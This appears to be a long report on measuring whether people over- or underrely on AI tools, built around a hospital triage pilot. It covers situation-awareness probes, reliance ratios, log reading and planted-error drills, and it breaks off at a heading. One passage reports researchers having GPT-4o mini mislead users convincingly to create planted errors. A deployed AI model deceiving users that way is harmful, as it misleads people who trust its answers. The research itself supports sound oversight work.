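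The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked regular users of three such systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were. The institute's president took this as evidence that users poorly understood the technology's limits. That may be right, but a driver can know that the car might miss a stopped lorry and still be comfortable eating lunch behind the wheel. To distinguish poor understanding from comfort with a known risk, the survey would have needed a question about what the car does when it approaches a stopped lorry.

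An older J.D. Power survey, reported by Streetsblog (2021), did test knowledge. It found that 37% of drivers understood what a self-driving car can and can't do, and that those who claimed to know "a great deal" were less likely to do well. Together, this survey and the 2026 one are a good reason not to let users certify their own understanding before a pilot test.

### Whether training helps

Training improves scores on knowledge tests. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, ran two experiments with 60 drivers each. In one, all the drivers learned what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they are unreliable, such as in bad weather. One group also answered questions and got feedback, and another also learned about drivers' failings, such as distraction and misplaced trust. The other experiment compared video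 training with training in a real car, and watching with practising. All participants took a knowledge questionnaire before and after training, then drove in a simulator through situations that the systems weren't designed to handle.

Every kind of training generally made drivers' knowledge more accurate. Feedback produced the largest gains, and training in a car worked better than videos. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that any of it significantly improved drivers' decisions about switching the systems off when they would be unreliable. With 15 or 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, passing a quiz is weak evidence that drivers will act on what they know, so a pilot test has to measure their decisions separately.

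The finding on feedback suggests a simple improvement for the hospital. After a nurse predicts how the tool will do on a letter, the tester can tell her the answer and the reason. Because this also trains her, the hospital would need new letters to find out whether she has learned anything that applies beyond the ones she has seen. People also have to use the training to benefit from it, as the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) points out in a report on designing training for drivers.

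### Asking in the middle of the task

A driver may know all the limits of her car and still not notice that it has just started to rain. Testers measure this knowledge of the present moment, called situation awareness, by asking users questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays, and ask users what is happening and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

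| What the question tests | Driver of a partly automated car | Person supervising a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Is there a vehicle in the lane to your left? | Which file did the agent change last? |
| Understanding | Is the car following the vehicle ahead or holding its set speed? | Has the agent tested that change? |
| Foreseeing | If you do nothing, will the car slow down for the next bend? | Will the agent's next step delete anything? |

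According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, such questions should be clear, matter to the task, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. In one flight simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions on paper over six freezes, turning away so they couldn't see the instruments.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The tester asks one question at a time, often after checking that the user is ready, and records the answer and the response time. A user who knows the answer replies at once, and one who knows where to look takes a little longer. Users therefore get credit in SPAM for knowing where to find information, whereas SAGAT requires them to remember it.

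*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) summarises 14 systematic reviews and recommends SAGAT as the current best practice. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected 85.5% of the differences in awareness that the researchers had expected to find, for example between two displays. It detected 94% in the 64 studies that used it as designed, with enough participants and a separate analysis of each level of awareness or each question. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

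These percentages are probably too high for both methods, since studies that find an expected difference are easier to publish. Mica Endsley, who invented SAGAT, also wrote one of the main comparisons of the two methods, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). Evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results is limited and mixed. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, though scores on questions about different parts of a task don't have to correlate.

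SAGAT interrupts the task by freezing it. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness* reports that three freezes stretched an eight-minute emergency-medicine scenario to 14 minutes. Reviews disagree about how much harm this does. Some call the method intrusive, but none of the 11 studies that looked for an effect on performance or workload found one. SPAM, which was meant to be less disruptive, made performance or workload worse in 6 of 15 studies. This is plausible because users have to answer while still flying or driving. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may mean that the user was busy rather than unaware. If users can put off the question until a quiet moment, the tester learns less about their awareness during busy periods, when it matters most.

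Probes can also direct attention. A driver who has just been asked about the left lane will probably watch it from then on. Testers can reduce this effect by freezing at random times and drawing questions from a large pool. They can also compare the first freeze with later ones, and include some runs without freezes to see whether people perform differently.

Testers can't freeze real traffic, so on the road they have to use SPAM or wait until the car has stopped. Office work is easier to interrupt. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise that paused twice a day until staff members had answered a quiz on their screens. The hospital could similarly interrupt nurses as they work through old letters, preferably at times they can't predict, and ask which of the letters still waiting is the most urgent.

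Someone can see a problem coming and still respond badly, so high awareness doesn't guarantee a good result. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

Having users rate their own awareness at the end, as in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), is much easier, but people can't report what they failed to notice. Most of the studies covered by Moens and colleagues found no significant correlation between SART and scores on SAGAT or SPAM. Ratings also depend on the outcome, since people who did well tend to assume they knew what was going on. In one study, people with higher SART ratings were more confident in their answers but less accurate.

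## Measuring overreliance and underreliance from recorded decisions

A nurse can know where a tool is weak and still follow it there, so a pilot test needs to record her decisions as well as what she knows about the tool. The hospital's record of each letter already includes the correct answer, the tool's mark and her final decision. The hospital can also record the answer she gives before she sees the mark.

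### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose the 20 nurses have finished their 2,000 letters. The tool was right on 1,800 and wrong on 200, and the records look like this:

| Nurse's first answer | Tool's mark | Nurse's final decision | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 1,500 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 210 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 60 |
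| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

The final decision matched the tool's mark on 1,500 + 210 + 60 + 50 = 1,820 letters, or 91%. This acceptance rate doesn't show whether the nurses trusted the tool the right amount, even though it is close to the tool's 90% accuracy, because it doesn't show which marks they accepted. With the same acceptance rate, the nurses would have been right on 99% of the letters if all 180 rejected marks had been wrong, but on only 81% if all 180 had been right.

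The results look worse when the letters are split by whether the tool was right. The nurses accepted 110 of the 200 wrong marks (55%) and rejected 90 of the 1,800 right ones (5%). Despite the different percentages, the numbers of mistakes are similar because right marks are nine times as common. A hospital that worked only on overreliance would fail to address almost half of the mistakes.

The nurses' first answers were right on 1,650 letters, or 82.5%. With the tool they got 1,800 right, or 90%, the same as the tool alone, because they corrected 90 of its mistakes but added 90 of their own. The hospital should also count urgent letters that ended up marked routine separately from routine letters that ended up marked urgent, since two teams with 90% accuracy can put very different numbers of patients at risk.

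### What the nurse would have done alone

On 1,500 of the letters where a nurse followed a right mark, she had already given the right answer. Counting them as good reliance gives the tool, and her judgement of the tool, credit that neither has earned. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out every case in which the user's first answer agrees with the advice. They define two ratios for the rest:

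- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the user corrects after right advice. Here it is 210/300 = 0.70.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the user keeps against wrong advice. Here it is 90/150 = 0.60.

Testers need separate scores for overreliance and underreliance. A nurse who always follows the tool scores 1 for overreliance and 0 for underreliance, while a nurse who never follows it scores 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5 for both nurses.

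Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's advice on each after answering, and could then change the answer. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without it and 69% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that highlighting reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant. That may be right, but the study could have been too small to detect a moderate fall in self-reliance. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Because its advice was no more accurate than guessing,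 participants' low AI reliance was partly sensible.

Other kinds of explanation have moved the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw which features mattered, and lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which was not a detectable change. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When the AI is usually right, following it slightly more often will raise appropriate reliance overall, even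 if people do so regardless of whether the advice is correct.

The ratios leave out the 50 letters on which the nurse and the tool made the same mistake. These mistakes may be the hardest to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The hospital should report the 50 letters separately.

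The ratios also depend on which letters a nurse first gets wrong. A skilled nurse makes mistakes only on the hard ones, where the right mark may also look implausible, so she can score lower on relative AI reliance than a weaker colleague. Comparisons between nurses are fair only if they judge the same letters. Splitting 150 letters among 20 nurses leaves only seven or eight each. Even the pooled 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.08, and more if the nurses differ a lot. Testers can plant wrong marks to get more cases.

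### A first answer, or advice at once?

The ratios require a nurse to record a first answer before she sees the system's mark, so she reads the letter first. In ordinary use, the mark may already be on the screen when she opens the letter, and she can skim. A test that collects first answers will therefore probably underestimate overreliance.

People may also stick to an opinion they have already formed. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they read the summary before the reviews, especially if the summary was negative. When people read the reviews first, the summary often changed nothing. Reading customer reviews is only loosely comparable to sorting referral letters, but the result suggests that showing people the AI's output after they have formed an opinion can increase underreliance as well as reduce overreliance.

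A forced first answer can also be a guess. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without AI declined to answer 35% of the time when they were allowed to. If the nurses cannot decline, the log will record their guesses as judgements. When a nurse guesses "routine" and then takes the tool's advice, the tool will appear to have changed her mind. An "unsure" button solves this, provided the hospital counts the letters marked "unsure" separately.

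Showing the advice from the start is closer to how most tools work, but it hides what the user would have done alone. If a nurse accepts a wrong mark, nobody can tell whether the mark misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone. Showing the advice from the start also hides her doubts. In the same experiment, people who saw the AI's advice declined only 1% of the time, and paying them for accuracy raised this to 7%.

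Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the clinician may matter less for accuracy than for these measurements. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosing test cases averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, with no significant difference between the two. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%.

The right design depends on how the hospital will use the tool. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists an independent first reading among the designs that researchers have tested, and recommends keeping it. If nurses will always answer before seeing the tool's mark, asking for a first answer doesn't distort the results, because it is part of the job. Otherwise the hospital could ask for a first answer on a random fifth of the letters and show the mark immediately on the rest. If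 the nurses' final accuracy differs between the two groups of letters, asking has changed their behaviour, and the ratios from that fifth don't describe ordinary use.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers don't agree on which of these letters count as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views. The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final decision. The appropriateness view is Schemmer and colleagues' and adds the first answer. The dominance view, which comes from research on high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. They classify the hospital's letters like this:

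| Letters | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500: nurse and tool right from the start | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| 210: right mark corrects the nurse | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| 90: nurse rejects a right mark | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 90: nurse rejects a wrong mark | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
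| 60: wrong mark misleads the nurse | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| 50: nurse and tool share a mistake | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

"Beneficial overreliance" is a poor name for a nurse taking good advice, and the hospital would do better to avoid it. The question behind the dominance view is still useful. The tool turned 210 wrong answers into right ones and 60 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 150 letters, which accounts for the full rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 90%. The traditional view doesn't require a first answer from the nurse, so it is the only view available when the tool's mark is shown from the start.

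The disagreement also affects the arithmetic. Papers report "overreliance" and "underreliance" as percentages of different things:

| Divided by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong marks, or all right marks | 110/200 = 55% | 90/1,800 = 5% |
| Only those where the nurse first disagreed with the mark | 60/150 = 40% | 90/300 = 30% |
| All first disagreements, whoever was right | 60/450 = 13% | 90/450 = 20% |

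The last row uses the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. That row shows underreliance as the bigger problem, while the other two show overreliance. Any team that compares its result with a published one should first check whether both use the same denominator.

Published results are a doubtful benchmark. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and only two used people who knew the field or were users of AI. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants earned 12 cents for each correct answer. A nurse has years of training, and how she handles a letter affects a patient, which might make her more careful than a crowd worker, or more tired of checking. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. In at least part of the work,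 20 of the 22 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, so researchers know much less about advice shown immediately, which is how most AI products present it.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong letters

A nurse can lose accuracy by following the tool too often or too rarely, or by following it about as often as she should but on the wrong letters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definitions of reliance don't separate these errors. It defines reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The nurses went with the tool on 270 of the 450 letters where they disagreed with it, so their reliance level is 60%.

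Guo and colleagues then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who picks between the person's first answer and the AI's. If she always picked the right answer when there was one, she would be wrong only on the 50 letters where both were wrong. If she had to follow the AI in exactly 60% of disagreements, as the nurses did, but could choose which ones, she would follow it on 270 of the 300 letters where it was right. She would keep the first answer on the other 180 disagreements, and it would be right on 150 of them.

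| Decision-maker | Letters right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 1,800 | 90% |
| The nurses | 1,800 | 90% |
| Ideal, but follows the tool in 60% of disagreements | 1,920 | 96% |
| Ideal | 1,950 | 97.5% |

The nurses fall 7.5 points short of the ideal. Only 1.5 of those points come from following the tool at the wrong rate, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 6 come from following it on the wrong letters, which they call discrimination loss. The hospital could therefore gain little by encouraging nurses to trust the tool more, or less, in general, and much more by helping them recognise the letters the tool gets wrong.

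No nurse could reach the ideal of 97.5%, because it relies on hindsight. Guo and colleagues also suggest a lower benchmark, which groups similar cases and finds the best rule for each group. Suppose 50 of the disagreements concern letters whose main finding is in an attachment, and the nurse's first answer is right on 45 of them. If she kept her first answer on those 50 and followed the tool on the other 400, she would get 1,500 + 45 + 295 = 1,840 letters right, or 92%. A fair target lies between 92% and 97.5%.

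That rule follows the tool in 400 of 450 disagreements, or 89%. By that standard, the nurses rely on the tool too little, even though they accept more than half of its wrong marks. Contradictions like this led Guo and colleagues to propose new definitions. Both descriptions are true because the nurses should defer to the tool more often on ordinary letters and less often on letters with attachments. A single instruction about how much to trust the tool can't correct both problems.

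Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had said, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. Another experiment used fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. A pilot test of such a tool can't show people and AI complementing each other, however well people use it.

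In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, either answering before they saw the AI's advice or seeing it at once. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first relied on the AI at closer to the right rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. Answering first may therefore keep people from accepting all of the AI's advice, but it may not help them recognize which advice is bad.

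The method requires a record of the user's answer from before they saw the tool's. It also assumes that the user then picks one of those two answers, whereas a doctor setting a dose can settle on a third. It doesn't show whether a nurse misjudged the tool or her own ability. But the hospital can choose the units for measuring losses, so it can count a missed stroke as a hundred times worse than a needless urgent appointment.

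### What live logs can show

Once nurses work on current letters, nobody knows the right answer at the time, and the hospital has only the traces they leave. Most traces can be read in more than one way:

| Log entry | Reassuring reading | Worrying reading | A way to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse overrides the mark | She caught an error | She rejected a right mark | Specialists review a random sample |
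| She accepts it within five seconds | The letter is short and obvious | She read only the mark | Compare with her own time on letters of similar length |
| She opens the attachment | She is checking the evidence | She is lost and clicking around | See whether her decision tends to change afterwards |
| She edits text the tool drafted | She corrected a mistake | She changed the style and missed the mistake | Compare the versions statement by statement |

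In the pilot, nurses overrode the tool on 180 letters, or 9%, again close to the tool's error rate. Half of those overrides were mistakes. A hospital that asked specialists to check every override would discover this but miss all 110 wrong marks that nurses accepted. Specialists therefore also have to check letters on which the nurse and the tool agree. If they checked a random 200 of those 1,820 letters, they would find about 12 wrong marks. That suggests roughly 110 accepted errors in all, though with a sample of this size the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 190.

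Waiting for outcomes is cheaper, but the results are skewed for months. A patient whose letter is marked urgent sees a specialist within days or weeks, so the hospital soon learns if the urgent mark was unnecessary. If a nurse wrongly accepts "routine", the hospital may not discover the mistake until the patient's turn comes, or may never discover it if the patient goes to another hospital. After one month the hospital would see many false alarms and few missed cancers, and might conclude that the nurses are too cautious.

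More correct overrides don't always mean better results either. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how radiologists treated first readings from an AI and from a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen setting it raised more false alarms. The researchers could separate these effects because they knew which women had cancer. With only a log of overrides, they would have seen radiologists who seemed alert to the AI's errors, but not the lower accuracy.

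Logs can be informative even when the right answer is unknown, mostly when an expected action is missing. If the main finding is in an attachment the nurse never opened, she can't have checked the system's mark. Opening the attachment is weaker evidence that she did check, because she may not have read it.

Testers should also count clicks on evidence separately from clicks on the AI's explanations, instead of treating both as checking. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less, while people who made more use of its explanations said they relied on it more. Reading an explanation may be closer to accepting the AI's answer than to checking it. People's own statements about their reliance can only partly replace logs. In the same experiment, stated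 reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the differences between people.

Collecting reasons makes logs more useful, and *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* describes systems that record each pathologist's overrides for later audit. But asking users for corrections can change their opinion of the system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a system that draws boxes around objects in photographs. Participants who had to redraw the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than participants who only said whether it was right, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. Believing that the system learned from the corrections made no difference. The effect disappeared when people instead adjusted lists of words that indicate a text's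 topic, a task that is partly a matter of opinion.

A mark of urgent or routine is more like the boxes, because it has a right answer. If nurses had to write a correction for every wrong mark, the pilot test itself might lead them to underrate the tool. The hospital could instead ask nurses for a reason on a random one in five overrides, which would also mean less typing.

### When the output is too long to accept or reject

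If a tool gives a number instead of one of two marks, testers can measure how far the user moves towards it. For example, if a nurse first estimates a wait of 10 days, sees the tool's estimate of 20 and settles on 15, the nurse has moved halfway, so the advice has a weight of 0.5.

Neither scheme fits a chatbot's answer or an agent's work. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. First, users go back and forth with the system, so there is no single moment of decision, and an early suggestion can shape everything after it. Second, a long answer can be partly right and partly wrong, and a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. Third, many requests, such as those for career advice, have no agreed right answer.

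As one remedy, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the AI's text survives. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version, usually relative to its length. It is easy to compute from logs but is a poor guide to safety. Suppose a drafted letter says "50 mg" where the correct dose is "5 mg". A nurse who corrects the dose deletes only one character but may save a life. If the nurse instead rewrites every sentence but keeps the dose, the edit distance is large even though the error remains. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest comparing the meaning of the two texts by computer, but this method may also give too little weight to a single changed digit.

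The proposal to score acceptance part by part is more promising. Suppose a chatbot drafts a reply to the family doctor, and specialists split it into 25 statements, 20 true and 5 false. Testers record whether the nurse left or changed each statement. Leaving a false statement counts as accepting wrong advice, and changing a true one counts as rejecting right advice. Specialists also have to list what the draft should have contained, because an omission leaves no statement to mark as false.

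Counting only caught errors would reward a nurse who changes everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, score caught errors together with correct statements left alone, using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone picks out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of false statements the user corrects and F the share of true statements she wrongly changes. Her sensitivity is

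d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell true statements from false ones. Because a share of 0 or 1 would make z infinite, testers add one half to each count and one to each total.

| | False statements corrected | True statements changed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful nurse | 4 of 5 | 1 of 20 | 2.1 |
| Suspicious nurse | 5 of 5 | 12 of 20 | 1.1 |

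The suspicious nurse catches every error, but she also changes twelve true statements in her letter, so she is much worse at telling errors from correct text. These scores are rough because they are based on only five errors, and Peh and colleagues advise combining several tasks.

The same theory can be used to work out how suspicious a user should be. Suppose nine statements in ten are true, and a needless change does as much harm as a missed error. The user should then change a statement only if what she sees is at least nine times as likely for a false statement as for a true one. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a needless change, the threshold falls to one, and she should change a statement if what she sees is even slightly more likely for a false one. The same readiness to change statements can therefore be excessive for a travel plan but right for a letter about chemotherapy.

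Peh and colleagues also check whether users understand the work they submit. After each submission, the testers switch off the AI and ask the user about the work. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the user submitted, even if the submission itself is wrong. This lets the testers distinguish users who made a bad decision from those who didn't read what they submitted. The testers record time but leave it out of the score, because someone who submits the AI's output unread is always the fastest.

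There is little evidence for this scheme so far. Peh and colleagues have tried it only on simulated test-takers, and they are developing the test as a commercial product. In their simulations, an AI given both a flawed draft and its source corrected every error in all 15 runs. A pilot test that lets users paste both into a chatbot may therefore measure the chatbot's checking rather than the user's.

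Where no right answer exists, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. If a person relied on the AI and didn't reach their goal, that would count as overreliance. This is workable for a travel booking, which clearly succeeds or fails. It is harder to accept when luck affects the outcome, since someone who follows sound career advice from an AI and then loses the job to a merger has not relied on the AI too much. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing many users with a similar group who worked without the AI.

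With agents, overreliance can also begin before the agent produces any output, when a user delegates a task it can't do. A log for an agent should include what the user delegated, which steps she could have stopped, and which results she inspected before using them. An agent may ask for approval fifty times in an afternoon, with forty-eight trivial requests and two for steps that would do damage. A user who refuses any two requests has an approval rate of 96%, so that rate is as uninformative as the nurses' 91%. Evaluators should check whether she refused the two harmful steps.

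## Planting errors and staging failures

An evaluator can learn little from two harmful requests in an afternoon, and a better agent would make even fewer. Any pilot test of a good system has this problem. If the referral tool is right on 90% of letters, 2,000 letters contain 200 wrong marks. If it is right on 99%, they contain about 20. When nurses accept 110 of 200 wrong marks, the acceptance rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 62%. When they accept 11 of 20, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 34% to 74%. Both intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. With only 20 errors, the hospital can't tell whether its nurses catch two-thirds of errors or a quarter of them.

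Even the narrower interval is too optimistic, because it treats the 200 decisions as independent. A nurse who accepts one wrong mark without reading the letter will probably accept others. If each nurse faces m errors, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same nurse, testers have to divide the number of decisions by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten errors per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 decisions then provide as much information as about 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 45% and 64%.

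| Nurses | Errors per nurse | Decisions | Worth as many independent decisions as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 143 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 211 |

Recruiting more nurses helps more than showing each nurse more errors, because at this correlation 20 nurses can never provide more information than 200 independent decisions would, however many letters they read. Each nurse's letters should also come from a larger pool. Otherwise, if all the nurses see the same ten wrong marks and one is absurd, they will all catch it.

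Planting errors is quicker than waiting for natural ones, because the testers already know the right answer to every letter they plant. The hospital would need 20,000 letters to collect 200 natural errors, and specialists would have to check many of them to find which marks were wrong.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations routinely plant errors, much as companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output and records whether the user notices. The procedure has five steps: choose the mistake, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm and debrief the user, and correct any overreliance.

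Hunter and colleagues' main example is a doctor who answers patients' emails with drafts written by AI. About one draft in 1,000 would contain a small but medically important planted mistake. The email system would stop the doctor from sending anything during the drill, but a doctor with an urgent message could suspend the drill. For work such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a training environment.

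Hunter and colleagues propose a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. They don't report having run it.

They count following wrong advice as overreliance only if the person would have done better alone. In the hospital's earlier pilot, at most 60 of the 110 wrong marks that nurses accepted met this definition. The hospital can apply the same test to planted errors by giving other nurses the same letters without marks.

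### Realistic errors that reach no patient

The best planted errors are the tool's own mistakes. The hospital has already run the tool on old letters with known answers, so it can show nurses the letters the tool got wrong, with the original wrong marks. If there are too few of these, the next best choice is mistakes by an earlier version of the tool, followed by invented mistakes.

Testers of a chatbot can have the model produce the errors. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user as convincingly as possible. When asked which heart condition causes a certain abnormal heart sound, the model named the wrong one and added a plausible explanation. This method is fast, but deliberate errors may differ from natural ones, which might come with a hesitant or muddled explanation that makes them easier to spot. Testers can check for this difference by mixing planted and natural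 errors and asking specialists to tell them apart.

The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. Suppose nurses catch 80% of wrong marks on typed letters but only 20% on letters with attachments. If the hospital plants equal numbers of both, the overall catch rate is 50%. But if four in five of the tool's natural errors involve attachments, nurses will catch only 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% of errors in real use. The hospital should report the catch rate for each type of error and weight the overall rate by how common each type is in real use.

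Changing the mark on a current patient's letter is dangerous, because the tester has to intercept the nurse's decision before anyone acts on it. Adding an old letter under an invented name is safer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, used this approach with mammograms in an American hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms with fictitious names, dates of birth and records to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They kept the results out of the official reporting system, and radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

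Half of the planted mammograms showed no cancer. The hospital likewise needs to plant some letters with correct marks. Otherwise, a nurse who spots something odd about a planted letter, such as an old date, will know that the mark is wrong. The correctly marked letters also show how often nurses reject good advice. Some nurses phone the family doctor when a letter is unclear, so the phone number on each planted letter should reach someone on the test team.

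### How often to plant them

Evans and colleagues gradually added planted mammograms to a clinic's real cases to test whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months after the planting ended, six of them read all 100 planted mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

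The two settings differed in the share of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues reply that this would have produced the opposite result, because people should try harder when the patients seem real. The study did not involve AI, but a nurse looking for the tool's mistakes is also looking for something rare. A short test in which half the marks are wrong will therefore probably make her look more alert than she is at work.

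A test with a realistic error rate takes time. If the tool is wrong on 1% of letters and the hospital plants wrong marks on another 1%, each nurse has to handle about 1,000 letters to see ten planted errors, which takes four working weeks at 50 letters a day. A hospital that needs results sooner would do better to recruit more nurses than to raise the rate.

### A million planted threats

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the machine shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, to avoid missing a real threat.

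In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines showed a planted image for 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them this way. Buser and colleagues compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

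Screeners found planted items more often than smuggled ones, so a 90% hit rate on planted images doesn't mean that a screener will find 90% of real threats. Some planted images are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items projected onto a tray of loose belongings and 8% for items projected into bags. A hospital could make the same mistake by planting an urgent mark on a letter about a routine hearing test.

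Planted errors also become less useful over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over four years, but the data can't show whether screeners improved or came to recognise the planted images. As the rate approached 90%, screeners' scores bunched together near the top, which made it harder to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

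Their most useful result for a pilot test is the number of planted images needed to measure an individual screener's performance reliably. When the average hit rate was below 90%, a screener's score needed about 100 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect the screener, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average over the four years. Ten planted errors would give a reliability of only about 0.2, according to the formula that relates a questionnaire's length to its reliability.

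That is an argument against flagging individuals, as Hunter and colleagues suggest. If one email in 1,000 contained a planted mistake, a doctor would have to answer 100,000 emails to encounter 100 planted mistakes. Doctors may differ from each other more than trained screeners do, and fewer planted mistakes would then be enough, but a handful can still measure only a department's performance.

### Staged failures in cars and aircraft

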